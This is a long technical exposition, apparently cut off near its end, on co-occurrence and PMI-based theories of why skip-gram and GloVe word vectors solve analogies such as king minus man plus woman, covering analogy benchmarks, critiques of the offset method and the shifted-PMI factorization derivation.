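# Co-occurrence theories of why word vectors solve analogies by addition and subtraction

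## Word vectors, co-occurrence counts and the king–queen example

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of d numbers that represents a word. Computer programs learn these lists from a large body of text (a corpus), using only which words appear near which others. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, which both appear near *eye* and *examined*. The dimension d is usually between 50 and 1,000, while the vocabulary size n ranges from tens of thousands of words to more than a million.

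In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google drew wide attention to the strange fact that adding and subtracting these vectors can solve analogies. Subtracting the vector of *man* from that of *king* and adding that of *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is *queen*. Similarly, *Paris* − *France* + *Italy* gives *Rome*. Although the training doesn't involve analogies, the best-known explanations attribute the effect to the statistics of which words occur together, especially the ratios between co-occurrence probabilities.

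### From text to pointwise mutual information

The raw data are counts of word pairs. A program slides a window along the text and pairs the middle word, w, with each of the other words in the window, called context words and written χ. For example, with a window of four words on each side and the phrase "is traditionally followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", the program records eight pairs for the middle word *cherry*, including (*cherry*, *followed*) and (*cherry*, *pie*). It then moves one word along, and *pie* becomes the middle word. At the end of the corpus, the program has a table of counts with n rows and n columns, and most of the entries are zero.

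Jurafsky and Martin print a small corner of such a table, from Wikipedia:

| | pie | sugar | data | computer | result | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 85 | 3,447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 378 | 7,703 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 5,673 | 4,997 | 473 | 11,716 |

The book's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* treats these 11,716 pairs as the whole corpus. The co-occurrence probability p(w, χ) is the share of all pairs that consist of w and χ, so p(*cherry*, *pie*) = 442/11,716 = 0.0377. The totals give the single-word probabilities p(*cherry*) = 486/11,716 = 0.0415 and p(*pie*) = 512/11,716 = 0.0437. The conditional probability p(χ|w) is the share of w's pairs that contain χ, so p(*pie*|*cherry*) = 442/486 = 0.91.

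If *cherry* and *pie* had nothing to do with each other, their pair would have probability 0.0415 × 0.0437, about 0.0018. The real figure is 20.8 times as large. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that factor:

PMI(w, χ) = log [ p(w, χ) / (p(w) p(χ)) ] = log p(χ|w) − log p(χ)

With natural logarithms, PMI(*cherry*, *pie*) = log 20.8 = 3.04. (The appendix uses base 2, which gives 4.38.) *Information* and *data* occur together nine times as often as *cherry* and *pie*, but their PMI is only 0.07 because both words are so common in this table that they would occur together nearly as often by chance. *Cherry* and *computer* occur together much less often than expected by chance, so their PMI is −4.64.

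PMI has three problems that matter for any theory that relies on it. The first is that *strawberry* never occurs with *computer* here, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Most cells in a real table have this problem. A common fix is positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every negative value with zero. The second is that rare words tend to get very high PMI from only a few co-occurrences. The third is that negative values are hard to estimate. If two words each have probability one in a million, their pair would have probability one in a million million by chance, and only an enormous corpus could show that they occur together less often than that.

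### Comparing vectors

A row of the table is already a vector, though one with very many entries. The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both have large values in the same places. It also grows with the length of the vectors, which favours frequent words. The cosine corrects for this by dividing the inner product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin use only the counts for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, and get a cosine of 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

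### What SGNS and GloVe learn

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, a simple model that learns word vectors by predicting the neighbours of each word. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, a training method that needs less computation. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) is part of the widely used word2vec software. It learns two vectors for each word, a word vector v(w) for when the word's neighbours are being predicted and a context vector c(χ) for when the word is itself a neighbour.

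SGNS learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. For each observed pair (w, χ) the program draws k random words χ₁, …, χₖ and adjusts the vectors a little so as to increase

log σ(v(w)·c(χ)) + log σ(−v(w)·c(χ₁)) + … + log σ(−v(w)·c(χₖ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sum grows when the observed pair has a large inner product and the random pairs have small ones. After the phrase "apricot jam", for instance, the vector of *apricot* moves towards the context vector of *jam* and away from those of random words such as *Tolstoy*. The vectors start out random, and the program repeats this step across the whole corpus. Mikolov and colleagues recommended k between 5 and 20 for small corpora and between 2 and 5 for large ones. They drew the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which favours rare words slightly: in a vocabulary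 of two words with shares of 99% and 1%, the shares become 97% and 3%. They also threw out many occurrences of very frequent words before training. At their usual setting a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Both adjustments change the statistics behind the vectors, so a derivation from plain counts describes a slightly idealised SGNS.

GloVe, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counts first and trains afterwards. Its table X gives less weight to distant neighbours: a pair r words apart adds 1/r to the count. The program then looks for word vectors, context vectors and one extra number (a bias) for each word and each context word such that

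v(w)·c(χ) + bias(w) + bias(χ) ≈ log X(w, χ).

GloVe minimises the squared errors of this fit over the non-zero cells, skipping the 75–95% of the table that is zero. Each error is weighted so that rare, noisy pairs matter less. The weight rises with the count until the count reaches 100, then stays constant so that very frequent pairs do not dominate. Pennington and colleagues used the sum v(w) + c(w) as each word's final vector, whereas users of SGNS often keep v(w) and discard the context vectors.

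### Three tools from linear algebra

Both methods compress an n × n table into lists of only d numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to do this. It writes a matrix M as a product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are at right angles to one another, as are the columns of V, and Σ holds non-negative "singular values" in order of size. Keeping only the d largest singular values gives the closest matrix to M, in squared error, of rank at most d, meaning that it can be written as the product of an n × d and a d × n matrix. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, used SVD to make word and context vectors from a table of PMI values without any neural training. The reconstruction error is the difference between the inner products of the vectors and the matrix they should reproduce.

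An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives the same vector times a number, called its eigenvalue. A co-occurrence table is a symmetric matrix if "w near χ" counts the same as "χ near w". The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with the largest absolute eigenvalues serve as its leading singular vectors, and we can use them to calculate what each of the d dimensions encodes.

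The pseudo-inverse gives the best approximate solution, in squared error, to linear equations that have no exact one. Let the rows of an n × d matrix C be the context vectors, and let y be a word's n PMI values. The system Cx = y usually has no exact solution because it has far more equations than unknowns, so we use the approximate solution x = C⁺y, where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C. Multiplication by C⁺ is linear, so if one word's PMI values equal a sum or difference of other words' values, the words' short vectors x satisfy the same equation.

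### The analogy test of 2013

Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig first reported the *king* − *man* + *woman* result for vectors from a recurrent neural network, a type of language model that reads text word by word. The skip-gram paper turned it into a large test. Each question has the form "a is to a* as b is to b*", with b* hidden: *Athens* is to *Greece* as *Oslo* is to what? To answer, the program computes a* − a + b, where each letter stands for the vector of the word, and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. It leaves a, a* and b out of the search, a rule that critics of the test have questioned. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named the procedure 3CosAdd and pointed out what it amounts to. If all vectors have length 1, the winner is the word x that maximises

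cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

For the royal example, that means a word close to *king* and to *woman* but far from *man*.

The test set, now called the Google analogy set, has 19,544 questions. Of these, 8,869 are semantic and cover five relations: two kinds of capital city, currencies, cities and their states, and male–female pairs such as *brother* and *sister*. The other 10,675 are syntactic and cover nine relations, among them *apparent* to *apparently*, *great* to *greater* and *mouse* to *mice*. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand and then combined the pairs into questions. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities and their states. Only an exact match counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong. Later papers often use fewer questions. Levy and Goldberg, for instance, dropped 286 that contained words too rare in their corpus.

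With a vocabulary of up to a million candidates, random guesses would almost never be right. With the same 320 million words of training text, skip-gram vectors scored 55% on the semantic questions and 59% on the syntactic ones, compared with 9% and 36% for vectors from the recurrent network. Scores rose with more text and more dimensions. They also rose by about ten percentage points when Mikolov and colleagues averaged the differences from ten word pairs instead of using one, as one would expect if each pair's difference were a noisy estimate of a shared direction.

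The scores have been stable since GloVe. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on newer text, with a vocabulary that includes *covid* and *blockchain*. The new vectors scored within a tenth of a point of the 2014 ones.

| Vectors | d | Training text (words) | Google set, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 53.3 | Mikolov and colleagues, January 2013 |
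| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 65.6 | Mikolov and colleagues, January 2013 |
| SGNS, k = 15 | 300 | 1 billion | 61 | Mikolov and colleagues, October 2013 |
| GloVe | 300 | 6 billion | 71.7 | Pennington and colleagues |
| GloVe | 300 | 42 billion | 75.0 | Pennington and colleagues |
| GloVe, retrained | 300 | 11.9 billion | 71.8 | Carlson and colleagues |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the Google set covers few kinds of relation. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups of ten: inflection (*student*, *students*), derivation (*able*, *unable*), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and encyclopedic facts such as an animal and its young. They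 give its size as 99,200 questions, though matching each word pair with the other 49 in its relation would yield 98,000. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS, so a theory has to explain the method's failures as well as its successes.

### Pairs of words and parallelograms

The difference between two word vectors, such as *king* − *man*, is an offset. Four word vectors form a linear analogy when two offsets are equal, a* − a = b* − b, which makes the vectors the corners of a parallelogram. Real word vectors satisfy this equation only roughly, but 3CosAdd can still return the correct word when its vector is some distance from the fourth corner, provided no other word's vector is closer.

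Neither SGNS nor GloVe has a training term that involves four words. SGNS adjusts its vectors for one word and one neighbour, real or random, at a time, and GloVe fits one cell of a co-occurrence table at a time. The effect does not depend on a neural network either. Levy and Goldberg ran 3CosAdd on rows of PPMI values, with no training or compression, and still got 45.1% of the Google questions right, against 62.7% for SGNS vectors from the same Wikipedia text. Much of the pattern must therefore be present in the co-occurrence counts before any vectors are learned. But those counts record only how often one word appears near another, and it is not obvious why they would place *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* at the corners of a parallelogram.

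## What the analogy test measures and what it does not

On the analogy test, 3CosAdd returns the word nearest to the point a* − a + b, and a word can be nearest for reasons that have little to do with offsets. A correct answer therefore does not show that the four word vectors form a parallelogram, and a theory of the test scores may differ from a theory of the geometry.

### Three similarities and the multiplicative rule

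For vectors of length 1, 3CosAdd picks the word x with the highest value of cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b). Levy and Goldberg preferred this form because it makes the method less mysterious. Words that share contexts have similar vectors, and the method adds two of these similarities and subtracts the third.

The sum also shows how the method fails, since one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?", with rows of PPMI values as vectors:

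| Candidate | cos with *England* | cos with *London* | cos with *Baghdad* | 3CosAdd sum | 3CosMul score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Mosul*, another Iraqi city, wins the sum because it is so close to *Baghdad*. *Iraq* is more similar to *England*, as a country should be, but both of those similarities are tiny. Levy and Goldberg's alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies instead:

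cos(x, a*) · cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. Embeddings can have negative cosines, so for them the method first rescales each cosine to lie between 0 and 1. Because the similarities are multiplied, only their ratios affect the ranking. *Iraq* is 1.6 times as similar to *England* as *Mosul* is, while *Mosul* is only 1.2 times as similar to *Baghdad* as *Iraq* is, so *Iraq* scores higher.

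The new rule raised the Google score of count-based vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%, and that of SGNS vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%. On 8,000 grammatical questions from Microsoft Research, it raised the score of count-based vectors from 29.0% to 56.8%, and that of SGNS vectors from 54.0% to 59.1%. Most of SGNS's apparent advantage over count-based vectors therefore came from the old scoring rule.

The two kinds of vector still succeed on somewhat different questions. On the Google set, both answered the same 57% of questions correctly, SGNS alone answered another 10%, and the count-based vectors alone another 11%. The count-based vectors did better on world capitals (93% against 78%) and worse on family words (60% against 76%) and past tenses (49% against 66%). Very common words caused some of the errors. The count-based vectors wrongly answered *who* to 138 past-tense questions, which the SGNS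 vectors never did.

### Leaving the query words in

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much the results depend on excluding the query words from the answers. He used the Google questions and SGNS vectors from Wikipedia and a large web corpus, with windows of two, five or ten words on each side. When he allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so *woman* − *man* + *king* is usually nearest to *king*.

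The point b + (a* − a) is at a distance ‖a* − a‖ from b. Its distance from b* is the length of the difference between the two offsets, a* − a and b* − b. If both offsets have length L and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the point is L from b and L√(2 − 2c) from b*. The correct word, b*, is therefore closer to the point than b only if c is greater than ½, which means the offsets are less than 60 degrees apart.

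L cancels out of this condition, which settles a disagreement about why the point stays nearest to b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) suggested in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that offsets are too short to move the point far from b. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) replied in *Analogies minus analogy test* that if the offset b* − b is long enough to reach b*, an offset a* − a of similar length should be too. They also found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The point stays nearest to b because the offsets point in different directions.

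Once the program excludes b, a word close to b has a good chance of being chosen, whatever the offset is. Linzen measured this effect using rules that ignore part of the analogy. With the five-word window, 3CosAdd scored 60%, a rule that ignores a and picks the word nearest to a* + b scored 31%, and picking the nearest neighbour of b scored 24%. With the two-word window, 3CosAdd scored 53% and the two simpler rules scored 12% and 11%. So the offset contributes, but how much depends on the vectors and even more on the relation. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%.

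Linzen also reversed the questions. If *debug* to *debugging* is a consistent offset, then *debugging* to *debug* is the same offset with its sign changed, and accuracy should not depend on the direction. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, as expected, because a state has many cities and only one counts as correct. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, where each country has one capital. Across relations, the changes in accuracy closely followed those of the nearest-neighbour rule (a correlation of 0.72). Much of the variation between relations thus comes from how often b* happens to be the closest word to b.

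### Distance from the answer

Rogers and colleagues found the same dependence in the broader BATS questions, using published GloVe and word2vec vectors. They grouped the questions by the cosine between b and b* and found that accuracy falls as the two words get further apart. This helps to explain the large differences between kinds of relation. With GloVe, 3CosAdd answered about 59% of the inflection questions correctly but only 8% of the derivation questions. (The paper prints these as 0.59% and 0.08%, apparently proportions with a percent sign added by mistake.) *Student* and *students* appear in much the same contexts, unlike *govern* and *government*.

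Whether an analogy succeeds depends on the example pair as well as on distance. Rogers and colleagues tested one target pair, *marry* and *remarry*, with ten different example pairs that had the same prefix. Only *apply* and *reapply* gave *remarry*. *Establish* and *reestablish* gave *marries*, *discover* and *rediscover* gave *marrying*, and *acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so the offsets of the example pairs must have differed. The margins were often small. In one case, the wrong word had a cosine of 0.52 with the computed point and *remarry* had 0.51.

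They also tested LRCos, which uses many example pairs at once. It trains a classifier to distinguish known answers, such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, from random words, then picks a word that is both close to *king* and likely to belong to the class of answers. LRCos was much more accurate than 3CosAdd, and keeping the query words among the candidates made almost no difference to its accuracy. The vectors evidently contain information about relations that one example offset does not recover, although LRCos also did better when the answer was nearby.

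The exclusion rule makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. In "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?", the answer is *white*, which the program is not allowed to give because it is one of the query words.

### Do the offsets share a direction?

Levy and Goldberg also tested a rule that compares only the offsets. This rule, PairDirection, picks the word x whose offset x − b is most nearly parallel to a* − a. It answered only 14.5% of the Google questions correctly with SGNS vectors and under 1% with count vectors. But on another test, which required only ranking a few dozen given word pairs, PairDirection did better than 3CosAdd (45% against 38% for SGNS). Their explanation is that many words lie in roughly the feminine direction from *king*, and most of them are not royal. A short list of related candidates removes that problem. PairDirection's failure on the full vocabulary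 therefore does not show whether offsets are more parallel than chance would make them.

Fournier and colleagues addressed that question. They first split the numerator of the 3CosAdd cosine for the correct answer into three parts:

(b + a* − a)·b* = b·b* + (a* − a)·(b* − b) + (a* − a)·b.

The term b·b* measures how similar *king* and *queen* are. Only (a* − a)·(b* − b) compares the two offsets, and the remaining term does not involve b*. With Google's published skip-gram vectors, the offset term was positive on average for all 40 BATS relations but almost always smaller than b·b*.

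They then measured the offsets directly. For each relation, they averaged the cosines between every two offsets and called the result the offset concentration score. A positive score is weak evidence, however. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, then every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including *France* to *Beijing*. So Fournier and colleagues also made mismatched pairs by shuffling the second words. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets exceeds one between two shuffled offsets, with 0.5 being chance.

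| BATS group | 3CosAdd, % correct | Same, query words allowed | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6 | 9.9 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

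Even for inflection, an average cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, closer to a right angle than to parallel. All four groups are nevertheless above chance in pairing consistency, and inflection is far above it. The encyclopedic relations are the most revealing. Their offsets are more parallel than those of derivation, but shuffling the pairs hardly changes this. Most of that alignment comes from where the categories lie. Fournier and colleagues even got a higher average cosine, 0.260, by pairing words at random from mismatched encyclopedic categories. (The encyclopedic score also rises slightly when the program may return query words, probably because of questions like the one about sugar.)

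Logic partly explains the near-zero figure for dictionary relations. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) point out in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* that the relation between opposites runs both ways, from *possible* to *impossible* and from *impossible* to *possible*. A single offset for both directions would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. The same is true of synonyms. A theory should therefore predict that such relations fail to form parallelograms, but it doesn't need to explain why.

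Test scores and offset consistency can also rank embeddings differently. Numberbatch, an embedding that draws on a hand-built knowledge graph as well as text, had the highest pairing consistency for inflection (0.924) but answered only 36% of the inflection questions correctly, about half as many as the skip-gram vectors.

### One direction plus a large remainder

These weak alignments seem to conflict with an earlier measurement by Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) in *RAND-WALK*, which also proposes a theory of word vectors based on a random-walk model of text. For each relation in the Google set, they computed the singular vectors of a matrix containing all the offsets. The first singular vector is the direction that accounts for the largest share of the offsets' combined squared length. Over all relations, the average cosine between an offset and this direction was 0.51 (0.58 for semantic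 relations and 0.46 for syntactic ones), compared with 0.035 for the second singular vector. Arora and colleagues took this as clear support for their view that each relation corresponds to one direction, with the rest of each offset behaving like random noise.

The two results measure different angles. Fournier and colleagues compared offsets with each other, and Arora and colleagues compared them with a common axis. Suppose that a relation has N offsets, each scaled to length 1, and that the average cosine between two of them is s. Their mean vector then has squared length 1/N + (1 − 1/N)s. The average cosine between the offsets and the direction of their mean is equal to the length of the mean, so

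average cosine with the mean direction = √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)s).

For large N this is close to √s. An average of 0.51 with the shared direction therefore implies an average of about 0.26 between two offsets, or 0.22 if the relation has just 20 pairs. (The first singular vector is not exactly the mean direction, but the two nearly coincide when the offsets share one main direction.) Conversely, the 0.295 that Fournier and colleagues found for inflection becomes 0.56 with N = 50, well within the range of 0.35 to 0.72 that Arora and colleagues found for individual relations. Two offsets can therefore differ widely while each still agrees fairly well with the average of all the offsets.

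The average of 0.51 is less impressive than it looks. By the same formula, fifty offsets at right angles to one another would still have an average cosine of 0.14 with their mean, and the shuffled encyclopedic pairs, with s = 0.170, would reach 0.43. Arora and colleagues did not compare their figures with shuffled pairs. Some of the 0.58 for semantic relations, which are mostly about places, probably reflects the separation of categories rather than the matching of particular countries with particular capitals.

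The figure of 0.035 is an average of positive and negative cosines, which cancel. Within individual relations, these cosines have standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.30, so offsets do extend along the second direction, some one way and some the other. The first direction still stands out, since it accounts for a little over a quarter of a typical offset's squared length and the second for about 6%, but most of the offset lies outside it.

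Arora and colleagues used that direction to improve analogy scores. They grouped all the offsets in the test into 30 clusters and replaced each example offset with the first singular vector of its cluster. This raised the Google score of skip-gram vectors from 70% to 80%, and that of their own vectors from 71% to 79%. They called this cheating because it exploits the fact that the test repeats each relation many times. The gain is still good evidence for a shared direction, because replacing an offset with an estimate of that direction would not help if there were none.

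### Recent tests

Newer work still uses the parallelogram method and still questions it. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) reports results for offset methods alongside results for rules that use only similarity to the query words, much as Linzen recommended. Feucht and colleagues ran the offset test inside Llama-2-7b, a large language model, on the vectors the model computes for each word as it reads. Accuracy was 47% with the raw vectors and 80% after they multiplied the vectors by weights from the parts of the model that copy word meanings. These scores are not comparable with the older ones because the candidate answers were limited to words in the task at hand. For some grammatical relations, the wrong answer was often a query word, as Linzen had found.

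*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) uses GloVe vectors to test which rule best predicts the answers that people and six language models give to 846 open-ended analogies. Ranking words by their similarity to b gave the actual answers a better average rank than the parallelogram did. But a few very bad misses dominate that average. For human answers, 1% of responses account for half of the parallelogram's mean rank. The parallelogram did better near the top of the list, and similarity to b overtook it only at rank 33 for people and rank 80 for the models.

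Liu and colleagues also recruited 390 people to rate how well each answer preserved the relation. The language models' answers beat the human ones by a wider margin when their offsets were closer to parallel with a* − a, and by a slightly smaller margin when they were more similar to b. The direction of an offset therefore carries information about the relation that closeness does not, although its correlation with the ratings was only 0.19.

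### What a theory has to explain

A theory could try to explain success on the test, a shared direction, or an exact parallelogram. Success on the test is the easiest to explain and the least informative, because a theory of why *king* is near *queen* would already explain part of it. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, which tests one of the proposed explanations, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) warn against theories that explain only the score.

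The claim that a relation has a shared direction means that the offsets of correctly matched pairs should, on average, be more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. The difference should be large for inflection and small for many facts about the world. The evidence supports this claim best, but each offset can still differ greatly from the shared direction.

Exact parallelograms, the strictest of the three targets, arise in simple mathematical settings. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people who differ only in whether they write and whether they are published. If vectors represent both features exactly in the fewest possible dimensions, the people's four vectors must form a parallelogram. The paper distinguishes this result from the approximate parallelograms of trained embeddings, which it attributes to co-occurrence statistics. The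 approximation is rough in real embeddings. If two offsets have equal length and a cosine of 0.295, the point a* − a + b misses b* by about 1.2 times their length. A derivation of exact equality must therefore also account for errors larger than the offsets.

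## Skip-gram as factorization of a matrix of pointwise mutual information

SGNS never calculates PMI, but Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that its training nevertheless aims at PMI. With enough dimensions, the best possible vectors satisfy

v(w)·c(χ) = PMI(w, χ) − log k

for every word w and context word χ. To factorize a matrix is to write it as a product of other matrices. Here, the word vectors multiplied by the context vectors give an n × n table of inner products, and the equation identifies that table as the PMI table with log k subtracted from every cell. Most later theories of analogies start from this link between vectors and counts.

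### Deriving the optimum

For a word w and a context word χ, we collect every term of the training sum that contains the inner product of their vectors, x = v(w)·c(χ). We write #(w, χ) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(χ) for the number of pairs that contain each word, and T for the total number of pairs.

Each real occurrence of the pair contributes log σ(x), and there are A = #(w, χ) of them. The program also draws χ by chance as a fake neighbour of w. It draws k random words for each of the #(w) pairs that contain w, and each draw gives χ with probability #(χ)/T. On average this happens B = k·#(w)·#(χ)/T times, and each time contributes log σ(−x). The total is

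A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x).

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and that of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

A σ(−x) = B σ(x).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, it follows that eˣ = A/B, and therefore

x = log [ #(w, χ)·T / (#(w)·#(χ)) ] − log k = PMI(w, χ) − log k.

This is a maximum, because the second derivative, −(A + B)σ(x)σ(−x), is always negative.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pairs, of which 1,000 contain the word, 5,000 contain the context word and 200 contain both. We would expect 1,000 × 5,000/1,000,000 = 5 joint occurrences by chance, so the PMI is log(200/5) = log 40 = 3.69. With k = 5, SGNS trains on 200 real examples of the pair and about 25 fake ones. The optimal inner product is log(200/25) = log 8 = 2.08, which is also 3.69 − log 5. The predicted probability that the pair is real is then σ(2.08) = 8/9, which matches the share of real examples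 among the 225. PMI appears because SGNS learns to classify pairs as real or fake, and the log-odds that a pair is real depend on how much more often it occurs than expected by chance.

The constant log k comes from the programmer's choice of k and has nothing to do with language. With k = 5, it should shift the inner product of two unrelated words from 0 to −1.61. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, compared typical shifts with the PMI values of real word pairs and judged the shift large enough to matter. The shift cancels when one word's row is subtracted from another's, so it is less of a problem for analogies than for similarity.

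GloVe has a similar target. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) points out that if GloVe's biases were fixed at log #(w) and log #(χ), it would factorize the PMI matrix shifted by a different constant from skip-gram's, except for the empty cells, which GloVe skips. But GloVe learns its biases, so it may not arrive at this factorization.

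### Sampling, empty cells and unfinished training

The derivation assumes that the program draws fake neighbours in proportion to word frequency, that every pair occurs at least once, that training reaches the optimum, and that each inner product can vary freely. Ordinary word2vec violates all four assumptions, but some violations matter much more than others.

The sampling rule does little harm. If pₙ(χ) is the probability of drawing χ under word2vec's 3/4-power rule, the same derivation gives log [ p(w, χ)/(p(w) pₙ(χ)) ] − log k. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also gives this log ratio and notes that it matches PMI only if pₙ(χ) = p(χ). The new target equals the old one plus log [p(χ)/pₙ(χ)]. In the two-word vocabulary where the rule raises a rare word's share from 1% to 3%, this lowers all inner products with the rare context word by about 1.1. The correction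 depends only on χ, so it also cancels in a difference between two words' rows.

Empty cells are a bigger problem. If a pair never occurs, A = 0 and only B log σ(−x) remains, which keeps growing as x falls towards minus infinity, so there is no optimum. Such pairs are common. In *Why So Down?*, Salle and Villavicencio (2019) sampled 100,000 pairs from 3.8 billion words of Wikipedia, some from the text and some at random as in SGNS training, and 41.7% never occurred together. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) points out that ordinary linear algebra does not apply to a matrix with infinite entries.

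In practice, SGNS can give pairs that never co-occur a moderately negative inner product while adding almost nothing to the loss. With x = −5, each negative sample adds log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007. So the theory specifies a value for the cells with counts, but for the empty cells it implies only that the value should be low.

Methods that work on the table directly need actual numbers. Writing 0 in the empty cells is inconsistent, as Levy and Goldberg note, because two common words that occur together once would get a negative value while two that never do would get a higher one. PPMI avoids this by setting all negative values to 0. Levy and Goldberg added a version with the SGNS constant, shifted positive PMI:

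SPPMI(w, χ) = max(PMI(w, χ) − log k, 0).

With k = 5, the value for *cherry* and *pie* is 3.04 − 1.61 = 1.43, while the value for *information* and *data*, which have a PMI of 0.07, becomes 0.

Levy and Goldberg report that SPPMI comes within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the SGNS training sum. That cannot be right for the sum as they define it. Each fake pair that lands on a zero cell lowers the sum by log 2 = 0.69. At k = 15, the cells above zero hold pairs that occur more than 15 times as often as chance predicts, so fewer than one in 15 random draws hit them on average. At least 14 of the 15 fake pairs for each real one therefore land on zeros, which lowers the sum by 9.7 or more per real pair. Setting every inner product to −log 15 would lower it by only 3.7. In the published reviews of Levy and Goldberg's paper, one reviewer asked what these tiny figures meant.

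Whether clipping harms the vectors is a separate question, which Salle and Villavicencio tested. They trained 300-dimensional vectors to reproduce different parts of the PMI table:

| Cells used in training | Google semantic, % | Google syntactic, % |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cells only | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| Zero and negative cells only, clipped at −2 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| All cells, negative values set to 0 (PPMI) | 80.3 | 62.2 |
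| All cells, clipped at −2 | 80.3 | 65.1 |

The large gain from the first row to the third comes from including pairs that rarely or never occur together, even though they all get the value 0. Recording how far below chance two words co-occur adds nothing on the semantic questions and three points on the syntactic ones, so the undefined cells are less of a problem for analogies than for the mathematics.

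As for convergence, word2vec usually passes over the text only a few times, and it uses k random draws where the derivation uses an average over the whole vocabulary. The same reviewer suggested that a larger k might help mainly by making that average more accurate. Levy and Goldberg answered that training for more passes with k kept at 1 had changed accuracy much less than changing k did, but they did not publish the numbers.

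Fan's *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) tested the equation itself on the small Brown Corpus with 100 dimensions. The fitted values rose by about 0.70 for each unit of PMI, where the theory requires 1. A test like this cannot distinguish the effect of incomplete training from that of having too few dimensions. The estimate for the shift is hard to interpret because Fan's abstract gives log k the opposite sign from Levy and Goldberg's.

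### What too few dimensions change

Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the PMI table has about 36 billion cells. With 500 dimensions, the word and context vectors together contain 190 million numbers, or one for every 190 cells, so the inner products cannot all vary independently.

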